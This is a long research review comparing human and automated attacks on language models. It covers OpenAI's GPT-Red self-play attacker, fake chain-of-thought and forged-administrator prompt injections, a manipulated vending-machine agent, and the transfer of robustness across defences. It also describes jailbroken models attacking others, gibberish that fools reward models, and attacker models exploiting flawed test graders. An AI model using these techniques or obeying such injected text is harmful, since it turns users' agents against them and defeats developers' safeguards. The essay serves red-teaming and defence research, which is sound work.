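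Automated attacks can closely resemble human ones. In one session that Mulla and colleagues classify as automated, the target was a chatbot with access to a database containing a forbidden table. After 613 failed attempts, the model revealed the table's contents in response to a polite request that slightly misspelled the table's name. The request was a short English sentence that anyone could have written. The attack succeeded mainly through persistence, and Mulla and colleagues argue that a person would probably have given up after dozens of attempts.

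The number of attempts also partly defines the categories. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models for less obvious cases. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed about 15% of the time, and a session of 472 would almost always succeed. This is only an illustration, since the actual challenges varied enormously in difficulty, but it shows that the number of attempts alone could produce a large gap in success rates.

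Users also chose for themselves whether to automate. Those who write scripts probably know more about language models and care more about winning than casual visitors do, which would make automation look better than it is. But Mulla and colleagues point out that users tend to automate the harder challenges, which would have the opposite effect. The data can't show which effect is larger. Comparing success rates on the same challenge removes only the second problem, and it leaves very small samples. On one hard challenge the rates were 8% for manual work and 75% for automation, but only about four people used automation, of whom three succeeded.

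When people succeeded by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. This difference also partly reflects selection, since people have little reason to script an attack on a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a more ambitious kind of automation. To build it, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, to attack other models and so generate attacks for training the next model, GPT-5.6 (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI used self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and its opponents train against each other.

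In each round, the software picks a defending model and a task, and pauses the defender just before it reads outside material. GPT-Red receives some of the context and a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. It drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, and uses the result to revise it. Besides the defender's actions, GPT-Red often receives token probabilities and comments from judge models, so it gets more feedback than a contest participant.

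GPT-Red then submits a final version, and automatic checks reject anything that a real attacker could not have planted. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Training adjusts both models, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defenders learn to resist old ones.

Wallace and colleagues found that in early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. When they trained it against many defenders that resisted different attacks, it learned to look for each defender's weakness. The final training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent commercial models.

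Testing and revising attacks helps even without this training. In a separate experiment, a fixed attacker model succeeded on more test cases when it used its queries one after another to refine an attack than when it used the same number for independent attempts. Best-of-N sampling makes independent attempts, so GPT-Red's procedure is closer to that of human experts, who refine their attacks.

### What the 84% and 13% measure

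OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people in a replica of the arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to the announcement, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people succeeded on 13%.

The human figure can't be the share of scenarios that the contest's participants collectively broke. The collection compiled by Dziemian and colleagues contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario, so participants must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. The figure also can't be the success rate per attempt, because even the most vulnerable model in the original contest had a rate of only 8.5%.

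Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate. This may mean that OpenAI replayed a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.1 and 13% of them worked. Gray Swan had given OpenAI the contest's attacks on OpenAI's own models and on open-weight ones, so many of the texts may have been written for other targets. If OpenAI did replay them, it compared fixed human texts with an attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.1.

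In the same paper, GPT-5.5 without any special training did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack and could not test it. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. At least part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore seems to come from its access to the target. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence that GPT-Red's training worked, because both models could use the same tools.

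The human and automated attacks also come from different times. People wrote theirs in late 2025, before GPT-5.5 existed, and OpenAI published its results in July 2026. OpenAI built the attacker, ran the replica and reported the outcome. Outside researchers would need GPT-Red to repeat the test, but OpenAI keeps it internal because of the harm it could do. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it never produces.

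Two further tests suggest that GPT-Red's ability is not just a product of the scoring. On ten data-theft tasks outside its training, it kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. It also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

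### Who discovered the fake chain of thought?

OpenAI presents "Fake Chain-of-Thought", one of GPT-Red's attacks, as a new class of attack. It plants text that imitates the target's chain of thought (the reasoning the target writes out before acting), so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own conclusion. Wallace and colleagues describe an example that includes an invented company policy and reasoning about how to comply with it. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, and this more elaborate form emerged later.

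People were already using fake chains of thought as attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave this label to 13,878 attempts in the late-2025 contest, and it was the most successful of their 27 strategies. OpenAI credits the discovery to an early version of GPT-Red but doesn't give a date. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when they found it independently, and acknowledge that other researchers discovered it at about the same time.

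Under strong selection pressure, GPT-Red arrived at the strategy that worked best for the contest's participants, though it had no need to copy them. This overlap is more informative than who found the strategy first. The vending-machine attack also relied on a familiar trick, a forged sign that the message came from a trusted administrator. But human writing may have guided the search, as it may have for Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, because GPT-Red started from a model trained on human writing.

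### What experts miss and what automation misses

People are poor at exhaustive search because they lose interest and focus on prizes or easy successes. A scenario that nobody broke in a contest may be secure, or it may have needed another 500 variations. People also cannot guess which random misspelling or string of symbols will work if its effect depends on a model's internal state rather than the text's meaning, so contests are unlikely to produce attacks like GCG's suffixes unless participants paste them in.

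Unlike human experts, automated attackers don't tire, but they pursue their objective too literally. In OpenAI's training exercises, some attacker models learned to exploit badly written tests. One test forbade the defender to use special symbols, so the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. A person would see that this exposed a flaw in the test, not an important weakness in the defender. Automated attackers also work on the scenarios and goals that people set for them, whereas an expert may notice that the real weakness is elsewhere.

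The largest gap in the comparisons is multi-turn conversation. The arena allowed one planted text and one turn by the agent, so neither the human participants nor GPT-Red in the replica could escalate gradually. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than on single prompt injections. GPT-Red therefore outperformed people in a setting that suits its training and excludes one of the experts' main methods.

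Multi-turn attacks are also harder for an algorithm to search for. It has to choose an opening message before it knows how the conversation will go, and it can't tell whether a harmless-looking opening helped until much later. Each reply by the target can take the conversation in a different direction, so the computation needed to try every branch grows quickly. A person can keep a plan in mind and change it when a reply is unexpected. Language-model attackers can in principle do the same, and some of GPT-Red's training exercises involved whole conversations, but OpenAI's comparison with humans did not test this ability.

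The arena could support a fairer comparison than any of the three so far. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, and describes a three-week public bug bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use. An independent organiser could enter automated attackers in such a contest with the same targets, feedback and number of attempts as people. Reporting the success of one person beside one automated run, and of 100 people beside 100 runs, would separate the effect of skill from the effect of having many attackers. Allowing several turns would test the experts in the setting where automation has so far been used least.

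## Whether robustness to one kind carries over to the other

Developers can train and test a model only on the adversarial inputs they have, which today means public jailbreaks, contest entries and the output of known search algorithms. This work protects the model against other inputs only to the extent that robustness transfers to them. Few studies were designed to measure transfer between human-written and optimization-found inputs, but several include figures we can use to estimate it.

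### A measure of transfer

Suppose a developer defends a model against family A of attacks. Let a₀ and a₁ be A's success rates before and after the defence, and b₀ and b₁ the rates of another family, B. The share of the improvement that carries over is

T = (b₀ − b₁) / (a₀ − a₁)

If A falls from 80% to 5% and B falls from 80% to 60%, T is 20/75, or about 27%. T is 100% if A and B fall equally, and negative if the defence raises B.

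T can mislead if the two families start from different success rates. If B succeeded only 20% of the time before the defence, T could not exceed 27% in this example, even if the defence stopped B completely. T can also understate progress when attackers get many tries. Suppose a defence cuts the success rate of a single type B attempt from 5% to 0.5%. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from nearly 100% to 99.3%, so T is close to zero even though each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed.

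A high T also doesn't make a model safe, because B may still succeed often after its success rate falls. The remaining rate, b₁, therefore matters as much as T.

### Training on unreadable suffixes

*HarmBench* (2024), the paper behind the standard collection of harmful requests, also tested a defence called R2D2, which trains a model while GCG attacks it. The program keeps a pool of requests with suffixes attached. In each round it picks a few, improves their suffixes against the current version of the model, and then adjusts the model. Let f(t | x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with the compliant opening t, and let s be a fixed refusal. Two terms of the training loss are

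−log(1 − f(t | x)) − log f(s | x)

The first term of the loss lowers the probability of the opening that GCG optimizes for, and the second raises the probability of the refusal. A third term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. Because the suffixes change along with the model, memorizing a fixed list of them would not lower the loss for long.

The researchers trained R2D2 from the base version of Mistral 7B. They compared it with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base but was not trained to refuse harmful requests. The table gives success rates over all the text requests in the collection, with T calculated relative to GCG.

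| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | – |
| AutoDAN (Liu's version) | 75.0% | 17.0% | 91% |
| Human-designed jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 82% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 17% |
| Persuasion | 32.9% | 24.3% | 13% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

The apparently excellent result on human-designed jailbreaks may not be evidence of transfer, because the jailbreaks added almost nothing to either model's compliance. Without any disguise, Zephyr already complied with just over 65% of the requests and R2D2 with 14.2%. R2D2 had learned to refuse plain requests and Zephyr had not, which alone could account for the 82%.

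PAIR and TAP are a harder test. In both, a language model rewrites the request, reads the target's reply and tries again, and TAP explores several lines of attack in parallel. This is fairly close to how a person works, although an algorithm selects among the attempts. Both attacks kept most of their success, and on R2D2, PAIR worked more than three times as often as the unmodified request.

R2D2 resists AutoDAN, whose prompts are readable, so readability doesn't explain which attacks it resists. AutoDAN and GCG both search for a prompt that makes the model likely to start its reply by complying, and R2D2's training suppresses such openings. Both attacks also leave the request in its original words, while PAIR, TAP and the persuasion attack rewrite it. Either difference could explain why R2D2 resists AutoDAN and GCG better than the other three, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

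Zephyr is also not an exact "before" version of R2D2, because its developers had trained it further on preferences between answers. But T was also low for the specially trained versions of Llama 3 in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*. GCG's success fell by at least 50 percentage points and that of fluent sampled prompts by at most 12, so T was at most 24%. However, the attacker could try several samples per request, so the defences may have reduced the success of single samples by more than this figure suggests.

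### People against defences that stop algorithms

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people had 30 minutes each to get a full answer through an ordinary chat window. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the successes. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded.

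| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% |

Circuit Breakers alters a model's internal states to make harmful content less likely, and CYGNET is a closed system that uses related methods. LAT (latent adversarial training) trains a model to withstand artificial disturbances of its internal states. DERTA teaches a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. CYGNET's 0% comes from its developers' own tests of a smaller set of attacks, so it is not directly comparable with the human rate.

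People succeeded on more than 70% of requests against three of the four defences. Automated attacks did far worse against CYGNET and LAT, where no single algorithm succeeded on more than 5.8% of requests, but DERTA was weak against both people and algorithms. Automated results also did not predict which defence would do better against people, since CYGNET did better than Circuit Breakers against algorithms but worse against people.

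The gap reappeared with a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The share of questions whose answers people recovered was 25.6 percentage points higher than the share for all six algorithms combined. The test had only 43 questions, and people spent a total of 240 hours on them.

We can't calculate T from these results, because Li and colleagues don't report how often people succeeded against an undefended Llama 3. The 51.7% human success rate against Circuit Breakers could mean that the defence halved human success or barely reduced it. The study also left out defences trained on one particular attack, such as R2D2. It is good evidence that people can often break a defence that automated attacks rarely break, but we can't use it to work out how much training on suffixes helps against people.

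### Did people win because they had several turns?

Of the successful human attacks on the 240 requests, 91.6% took more than one turn, while each algorithm had to succeed with a single message. The defences might therefore be weak against multi-turn conversations, whether a person or an algorithm writes them.

Automated attacks also succeed more often with extra turns. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an attack run by a language model succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares six-turn attacks with single prompts for similar harmful requests and finds gains of up to 44.8% in the five categories where single prompts had done worst. That figure probably overstates the general effect, because categories chosen for their low scores would tend to improve somewhat on any second measurement. Comparing rates between papers is also risky. *MT-JailBench*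 (2026) shows that the measured success of multi-turn attacks changes substantially with the judge, since judges disagree about when partial progress counts as success.

These comparisons change two things at once. An attacker with five turns can spread the request over several messages and can also read four replies before writing the last one. To separate these effects, researchers have put the same content into both formats. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), prompts succeeded 24.1% of the time as conversations and 21.0% as single messages, but the difference varied widely between models. With Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single messages. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single message.

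Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the objection in *One-Shot is Enough*. For each of the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues had published, they merged the user's messages into one prompt, formatted as a list or as computer code. They then sent both versions to four ordinary models.

| Model | Original conversation | Single prompt, range over three formats |
|---|---|---|
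| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% |

The abstract gives higher rates for the single prompts, up to 95.9%, because it uses the best of the three formats for each conversation. The threshold for success was also fairly low, at 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. If we count only answers with the maximum score, GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 31.7% for conversations to between 15.6% and 22.9% for single prompts. The attacks therefore became less effective when converted to single prompts, but most still worked.

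Conversation seems to help people who write adversarial inputs mainly by letting them search for one that works. They use each reply to decide what to try next, and once they have found the right content, they can often deliver it in one message. Some tactics depend on having several turns, such as telling a model to carry on from its own refusal.

Ha and colleagues did not run the merged prompts on the four defences, which might resist them better than ordinary models do. Nasr and colleagues provide more direct evidence about Circuit Breakers. Their reinforcement-learning attacker wrote prompts without the gradual escalation that people used, and it reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests. The weakness of Circuit Breakers is therefore not confined to long conversations with people.

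### From human attacks to optimized ones

There is less evidence on whether training against human attacks protects a model from attacks found by optimization. *HarmBench* reports results for the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between the two versions, the success rate of human-designed jailbreaks fell from 24.5% to 2.8%, while the rate for suffixes found on open models rose from 38.9% to 42.5% (T = −17%). PAIR's rate fell from 46.8% to 35.0% (T = 54%).

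With the November version, undisguised requests succeeded 33.0% of the time, about twelve times as often as requests wrapped in a human-designed jailbreak, so adding a jailbreak made the model more likely to refuse. The tests can't show what OpenAI changed, but it had probably trained the model to recognize familiar jailbreaks. That would protect the model against those texts without making it much better at recognizing harmful requests.

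Llama 2 is a more favourable case. Meta trained the chat models through several rounds of manual red-teaming. On the 7-billion-parameter version, human-designed jailbreaks succeeded on 0.8% of requests and GCG on 32.5%. The rates for Vicuna 7B, which other developers built on the same base model, were 39.0% and 65.5% respectively. If we treat Vicuna as a rough "before" version, the success rate fell by 38.2 percentage points for human-designed jailbreaks and 33.0 for GCG, so T is 86%.

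Even so, GCG succeeded on about a third of requests with Llama 2, 40 times the human jailbreaks' rate of 0.8%. A developer who tested only with those jailbreaks would have thought the model almost perfectly robust. Part of this gap arose because GCG optimized each suffix on Llama 2 itself, while the human jailbreaks were fixed texts. People who could have revised their jailbreaks for Llama 2 would presumably have done better.

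Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for harmful content. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming produced only one full success against the classifiers, but that an automated search later got past them.

We can't say how much of the classifiers' resistance to people carried over to the automated search, because the human and automated attackers differed in more than method. The institute's search took months to develop, and Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop attackers with less skill and smaller budgets. But the result shows that a long record of people failing to break a system is weak evidence that it will resist a well-designed search. UK AISI recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. This could detect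 a search by its repeated attempts, whatever the text looks like.

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage successor. A low-compute check of the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. If readable and unreadable attacks disturb the same internal signals, as some of the studies of small models suggest, the first stage could catch both. Anthropic reports that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the new system, meaning one that works on many harmful requests.

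### Failure to transfer or failure to withstand a strong attack?

Nasr and colleagues attacked three defences that rely on training with adversarial examples. These were Circuit Breakers and two defences meant to stop prompt injections, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. The developers of all three produced the training examples with a mixture of simple rules and optimization.

None of the three defences withstood an attack designed for it. The attacker model succeeded in every case against StruQ, as it had against Circuit Breakers. A standard set of fixed injections succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, but the evolutionary search raised the success rate to 96%. The printed examples from both kinds of attack are in readable English. Most of those written for the trained defences were made to look like instructions from the system that runs the model, for example with a statement that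 other software needed the answer to start with a particular word.

The fixed injections that MetaSecAlign resisted were readable, as were the new ones. The new ones differed in that a search had adapted them to the defence, so the results don't clearly show that robustness to optimized gibberish fails to carry over to readable text. Similarly, when Li and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, PAIR succeeded on only 5.4% of requests, while the trained attacker succeeded on all of them. Both attacks write readable jailbreaks, but the trained attacker searches much harder.

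RPO, another defence in the study, failed against both kinds of attack. It adds a protective text to the prompt, and its developers had optimized this text against earlier attacks. Nasr and colleagues reached success rates of 96% with a gradient-guided attack and 98% with readable prompts from the attacker model. RPO therefore had almost no robustness to either kind that could carry over to the other.

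Showing that robustness does not transfer requires a defence that withstands a strong, adaptive attack of one kind but fails against a comparable attack of the other. R2D2 is the closest example. GCG succeeded on only 5.5% of requests, even when it optimized new suffixes against the finished model, whereas PAIR succeeded on 48.0%. This shows a failure of transfer only if GCG is a strong enough test. The branching token search by Xiao and colleagues did far better than plain GCG on Llama 2, and it might do better on R2D2 too.

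Data Sentinel may be a second example. This detector asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. Its developers reported that it caught almost all attacks, including those from GCG. Nasr and colleagues' attacker model bypassed it in every case by redefining the user's task in plain English. In one example, it turned a question about a message's sentiment into one about whether the message was spam, with sentiment as a clue. But if the GCG attack in the original tests was not well adapted to the detector, this too could be a failure against a stronger attack rather than a different kind of attack.

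If a defence fails only against a different kind of input, a developer might fix it by adding that kind to the training data, but if it fails against any attack that adapts, more examples of either kind will probably not be enough. Nasr and colleagues point to experience with image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks failed against new ones. Training against attacks newly optimized at every step did produce robustness, but only within the range of attacks that the training covered. R2D2 fits this description, since it resists the attack used in its training loop but remains vulnerable to attacks that reword the request.

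### Training without attack text

Training can cover a wider range of attacks by using changes to a model's internal vectors instead of attack texts. Embedding-space training alters the vectors that represent the input tokens, and LAT alters vectors deeper inside the model. At each step, an algorithm looks for a small change that pushes the model towards a harmful answer, and training then teaches the model to refuse despite the change. Because vectors can be adjusted continuously, this search takes much less computation than a search over tokens.

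There is also reason to expect broad protection, because every text corresponds to some sequence of vectors. A model that withstood all possible changes to a suffix's vectors would withstand every suffix of that length. In practice, training covers only some of the changes up to a limited size. A long fictional story might alter the model's internal state in ways that small changes never do.

In Li and colleagues' study, the LAT defence resisted readable and unreadable automated attacks about equally well. AutoPrompt and GCG, which search over raw tokens, succeeded on 0% and 2.9% of the requests, while PAIR and AutoDAN, which write or adapt readable prompts, succeeded on 5.8% and 0%. But people broke the defence on three quarters of the requests, and their successful attacks took 17 minutes on average.

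So the readability of the training attacks is probably not the main issue. The algorithms in that study used default settings and one message each, while people could study every reply and change their approach. A stronger automated attack might close most of the gap, as one did for Circuit Breakers.

*HarmBench* suggests training on several kinds of attack as a remedy. The three trained defences that Nasr and colleagues studied already used mixtures of a sort and still failed, so variety alone is not enough. A better test would train one copy of a model on suffixes, a second on readable rewrites and a third on both, using the same number of examples for each and attacks that adapt during training. Testers could then attack all three copies, both by hand and with an algorithm not used in training.

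### GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, on GPT-Red's prompt injections, which brought it closer to training with strong, varied and adaptive attacks. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

This improvement is large, but it doesn't directly measure transfer. GPT-Red used this attack, so Sol's training probably included similar ones. The improvement may well extend to attacks written by people, who used the same strategy in the prompt-injection arena. To check, OpenAI would have to publish how often the human-written versions succeed against both models.

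Training on GPT-Red's attacks may also not be the only reason scores improved. OpenAI began using such attacker models in training with GPT-5.3. Before that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), scores for resisting known injections through connected apps had already risen from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2. On stronger attacks through search and function calls, the score rose more steadily, from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for Sol.

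Sol also resists GPT-Red itself, though it resists direct injections better than indirect ones. OpenAI defines direct injections as attempts by the user to override the developer's instructions, and indirect ones as those that arrive through a web page, a file or another tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attempts and 3.77% of indirect ones. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attempts. These are averages per attempt, so an attacker who tries many times could have a higher overall chance of success.

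The system card's test of multi-turn jailbreaks is more informative about transfer. The jailbreaks are based on OpenAI's internal red-teaming, and the attacker probes the model and escalates over the conversation. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on this test, although GPT-5.5 was much more vulnerable to GPT-Red's injections. T is therefore close to zero for this pair of attack families.

GPT-Red's attacks were single messages meant to divert the model from its instructions, while the jailbreaks were conversations meant to obtain harmful help. Because the tests differ in several ways at once, the result can't show whether the number of turns, the attacker's goal or the source of the attacks limited how far robustness carried over. OpenAI also calls the jailbreak scores directional and expects them to change as it improves the test. Still, the scores are a reason not to treat success against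 prompt injection as evidence of general robustness.

Independent evidence on GPT-5.6 is limited. TechRepublic notes that the GPT-Red results come from OpenAI's own tests and that outsiders still need to check how well they apply elsewhere. The best outside evidence concerns jailbreaks of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The security site Penligent, summarizing the system card, says that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. The testers had much more access than ordinary users, and OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks they reported.

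OpenAI had also used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. If much of that search came before the final round of outside testing, it left weaknesses that other attackers could still find. However, UK AISI's attacks were not prompt injections, so they can't confirm or refute the gains from training on GPT-Red's attacks. How Sol would do against injections that people write and revise specifically for it is still unknown.

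## What AI systems produce when they are set to attack a model

An AI system can attack a model by writing the adversarial input itself, as GPT-Red does, or by writing a search algorithm that finds one. The resulting inputs can look completely different, because a language model that writes attacks normally starts from prose, while an algorithm that swaps tokens can return gibberish even if a very capable model designed it.

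### Language models as attackers

A model trained to refuse harmful requests will usually also refuse to help attack another model. In 2025 Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, described a way around this. A person first jailbreaks one model so that it will attack others. That model then tries strategies inspired by human red-teamers and learns from its failed attempts, which stay in its context. Used as attackers in this way, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded against GPT-4o on 93.0% and 91.0% of HarmBench requests, respectively. The attacker can also target the model it runs on, so a person may need to jailbreak a model only once and can leave the later attacks to the jailbroken model. GPT-4o is an old target, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

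Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, examined how an attack's success depends on the abilities of the attacker and the target. They fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing to attack, then tested them against 29 targets. Each attacker used PAIR, TAP, a persuasion attack, and Crescendo, which escalates a request over several turns. For each attacker and target, the success rate is the share of 50 HarmBench requests on which the best of the four attacks worked at least once in up to 25 attempts.

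More capable models were better attackers. Averaged over targets, success rose roughly in a straight line with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. More capable models were also harder to break, so Panfilov and colleagues modelled success as a function of the gap between the two. If a and t are the scores of the attacker and the target, as fractions, the gap is

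g = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

and the median trend across the targets is

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73·g − 0.79

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. According to the formula, an attacker at that level should succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 5% against one that scores 85%.

The trend leaves out four early Llama models, which were much more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training. Safety training may also explain some of the apparent effect of capability among the other models. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had better safety training, and the test score can't separate the two effects.

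### A forecast about people

Panfilov and colleagues also used the formula to forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models. They assumed that the human attacker scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula then predicts that the attacker will succeed on 11% of requests against a target that scores 95%, and on 2% against one that scores 98%.

No people took part, so the forecast depends on the assumption that a person attacks like a language model with the same test score. That may not hold, because a person who finds a trick on one request reuses it on the next, as Panfilov and colleagues point out, while each of their attacks started afresh on every request. The test score also comes from multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge more than the ability to manipulate. The forecast describes one attacker with a couple of dozen attempts, so it does not rule out success by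 a crowd like the one that broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 contest scenarios.

If models improve while people's abilities stay fixed, experts will probably find attacks less often, and testing will depend more on AI attackers. A developer would then want to know whether these attackers write the same kind of input as the experts they replace.

### How the wording compares with that of experts

Panfilov and colleagues call their attacks human-like, and any contest participant would recognize the strategies they list, which include role-play, emotional appeals, word substitution, putting a request in the past tense and breaking it into harmless-looking parts. But the resemblance is partly due to the instructions for such attackers, which describe the task and contain examples that people selected. If an attacker writes a role-play jailbreak just after reading several, we learn little about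 what it would have written without them.

The same researchers say that automated attacks did not find some strategies on their own. People discovered the past-tense trick, the splitting of requests and multi-turn attacks, which then worked on many models. So at least until 2025, language-model attackers were mostly good at applying human ideas. GPT-Red independently found the fake chain of thought, which is some evidence that this has changed, at least for attackers with far more training.

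One of the study's findings may help explain why the wording stays readable. When Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and swapped in better judge models, the share of requests for which an attack succeeded within 25 attempts hardly changed. Better judges only helped to pick the best prompt from those already written. Success in this setup therefore depended mainly on the prompts the attacker wrote, and 25 attempts are far too few for selection to turn a language model's prose into gibberish.

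Panfilov and colleagues also found that an attacker's success correlated most strongly with its scores in social-science subjects such as psychology, and less strongly with its scores in science and engineering. They speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion, a skill they would share with human experts. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because all of them were high and capable models do better at nearly everything.

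Neither Panfilov and colleagues nor Scale AI compared the wording of AI attacks with that of expert ones. Researchers could do so by giving an attacker model only a goal and the target's replies, with no examples or list of strategies, and then asking experienced red-teamers to tell its successful attacks from human ones. If they could not, the resemblance would not be due to examples in the prompt, but it could still be due largely to jailbreaks in the model's training data.

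### An attacker that cannot write prose

An AI attacker can also produce gibberish if something stops it from proposing prose. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built such an attacker in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. It targeted reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so if a reward model scores nonsense highly, a chatbot could learn to write nonsense.

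The attacker is a language model that writes an answer to a user's question. Before the reward model sees the answer, software replaces every token according to a fixed table, which turns fluent text into a jumble. The table either shuffles the vocabulary at random or matches each of the attacker's token numbers to the token with that number in a different model's vocabulary. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write whatever scored well after the replacement. Zhang and colleagues used no penalty for diverging from the original model. The attack needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients.

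The table shows average scores on 100 prompts for two reward models. The one based on Llama had ranked first on a standard benchmark.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Trained attacker, different vocabulary | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Trained attacker, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 14.8 |

Between 93% and 100% of the attacker's texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One of them, produced in response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, consisted of repeated programming terms, punctuation and scraps of several languages.

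The reward models gave low scores to random tokens and to the attacker's output before training, which averaged −18.2 with the shuffled vocabulary and the Llama-based model. Training must therefore have found particular patterns rather than just producing nonsense. Length also mattered, at least in the test with the different vocabulary. The first 1,792 tokens of a response scored only about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 scored above 30, so a check of only the opening would have missed the problem.

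This result weakens the idea that only gradient-guided search produces gibberish, because a language model can learn to produce it from scores alone. But Zhang and colleagues first had to scramble the attacker's vocabulary with a replacement table, which turned its initial outputs from prose into noise. Since the shuffle is reversible, the attacker could in principle have learned to write English through it, but its chance of producing an English sentence at the start was negligible. Training instead made the noise more effective.

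Zhang and colleagues compare two tables but include no run with ordinary output, so their experiment doesn't show whether the attacker would have drifted into gibberish without a table, simply because it was trained by reinforcement learning with no divergence penalty. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained did not drift into gibberish, judging by the examples they print. The comparison with GPT-5 also favours the gibberish, because nobody optimized GPT-5's answers for these reward models. Prose optimized the same way might have scored just as high. A reward model scores any text, but a chatbot has to interpret a harmful request well enough to carry it out, which may limit how much nonsense an attacker can use.

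### Agents that design search algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote attack algorithms, whereas in the experiments so far the AI system's own output was the attack. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of 33 earlier methods, most of them related to GCG. It designed a new method, ran it within a fixed limit on computation, read the score and tried again, about a hundred times per run. The agent was therefore searching for algorithms that themselves search for strings of tokens.

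The agents attacked two models. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open OpenAI model that reads a message, reasons about it and labels it safe or unsafe. The agents had to make it skip the reasoning and answer "safe" for requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meta-SecAlign-70B is the largest version of the model trained to resist prompt injection that Nasr and colleagues also broke. The agents had to make it print the word "Hacked" instead of doing the user's task.

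| Target | Test cases | Best earlier method | Best agent-designed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 40 | 47.5% | 80% |
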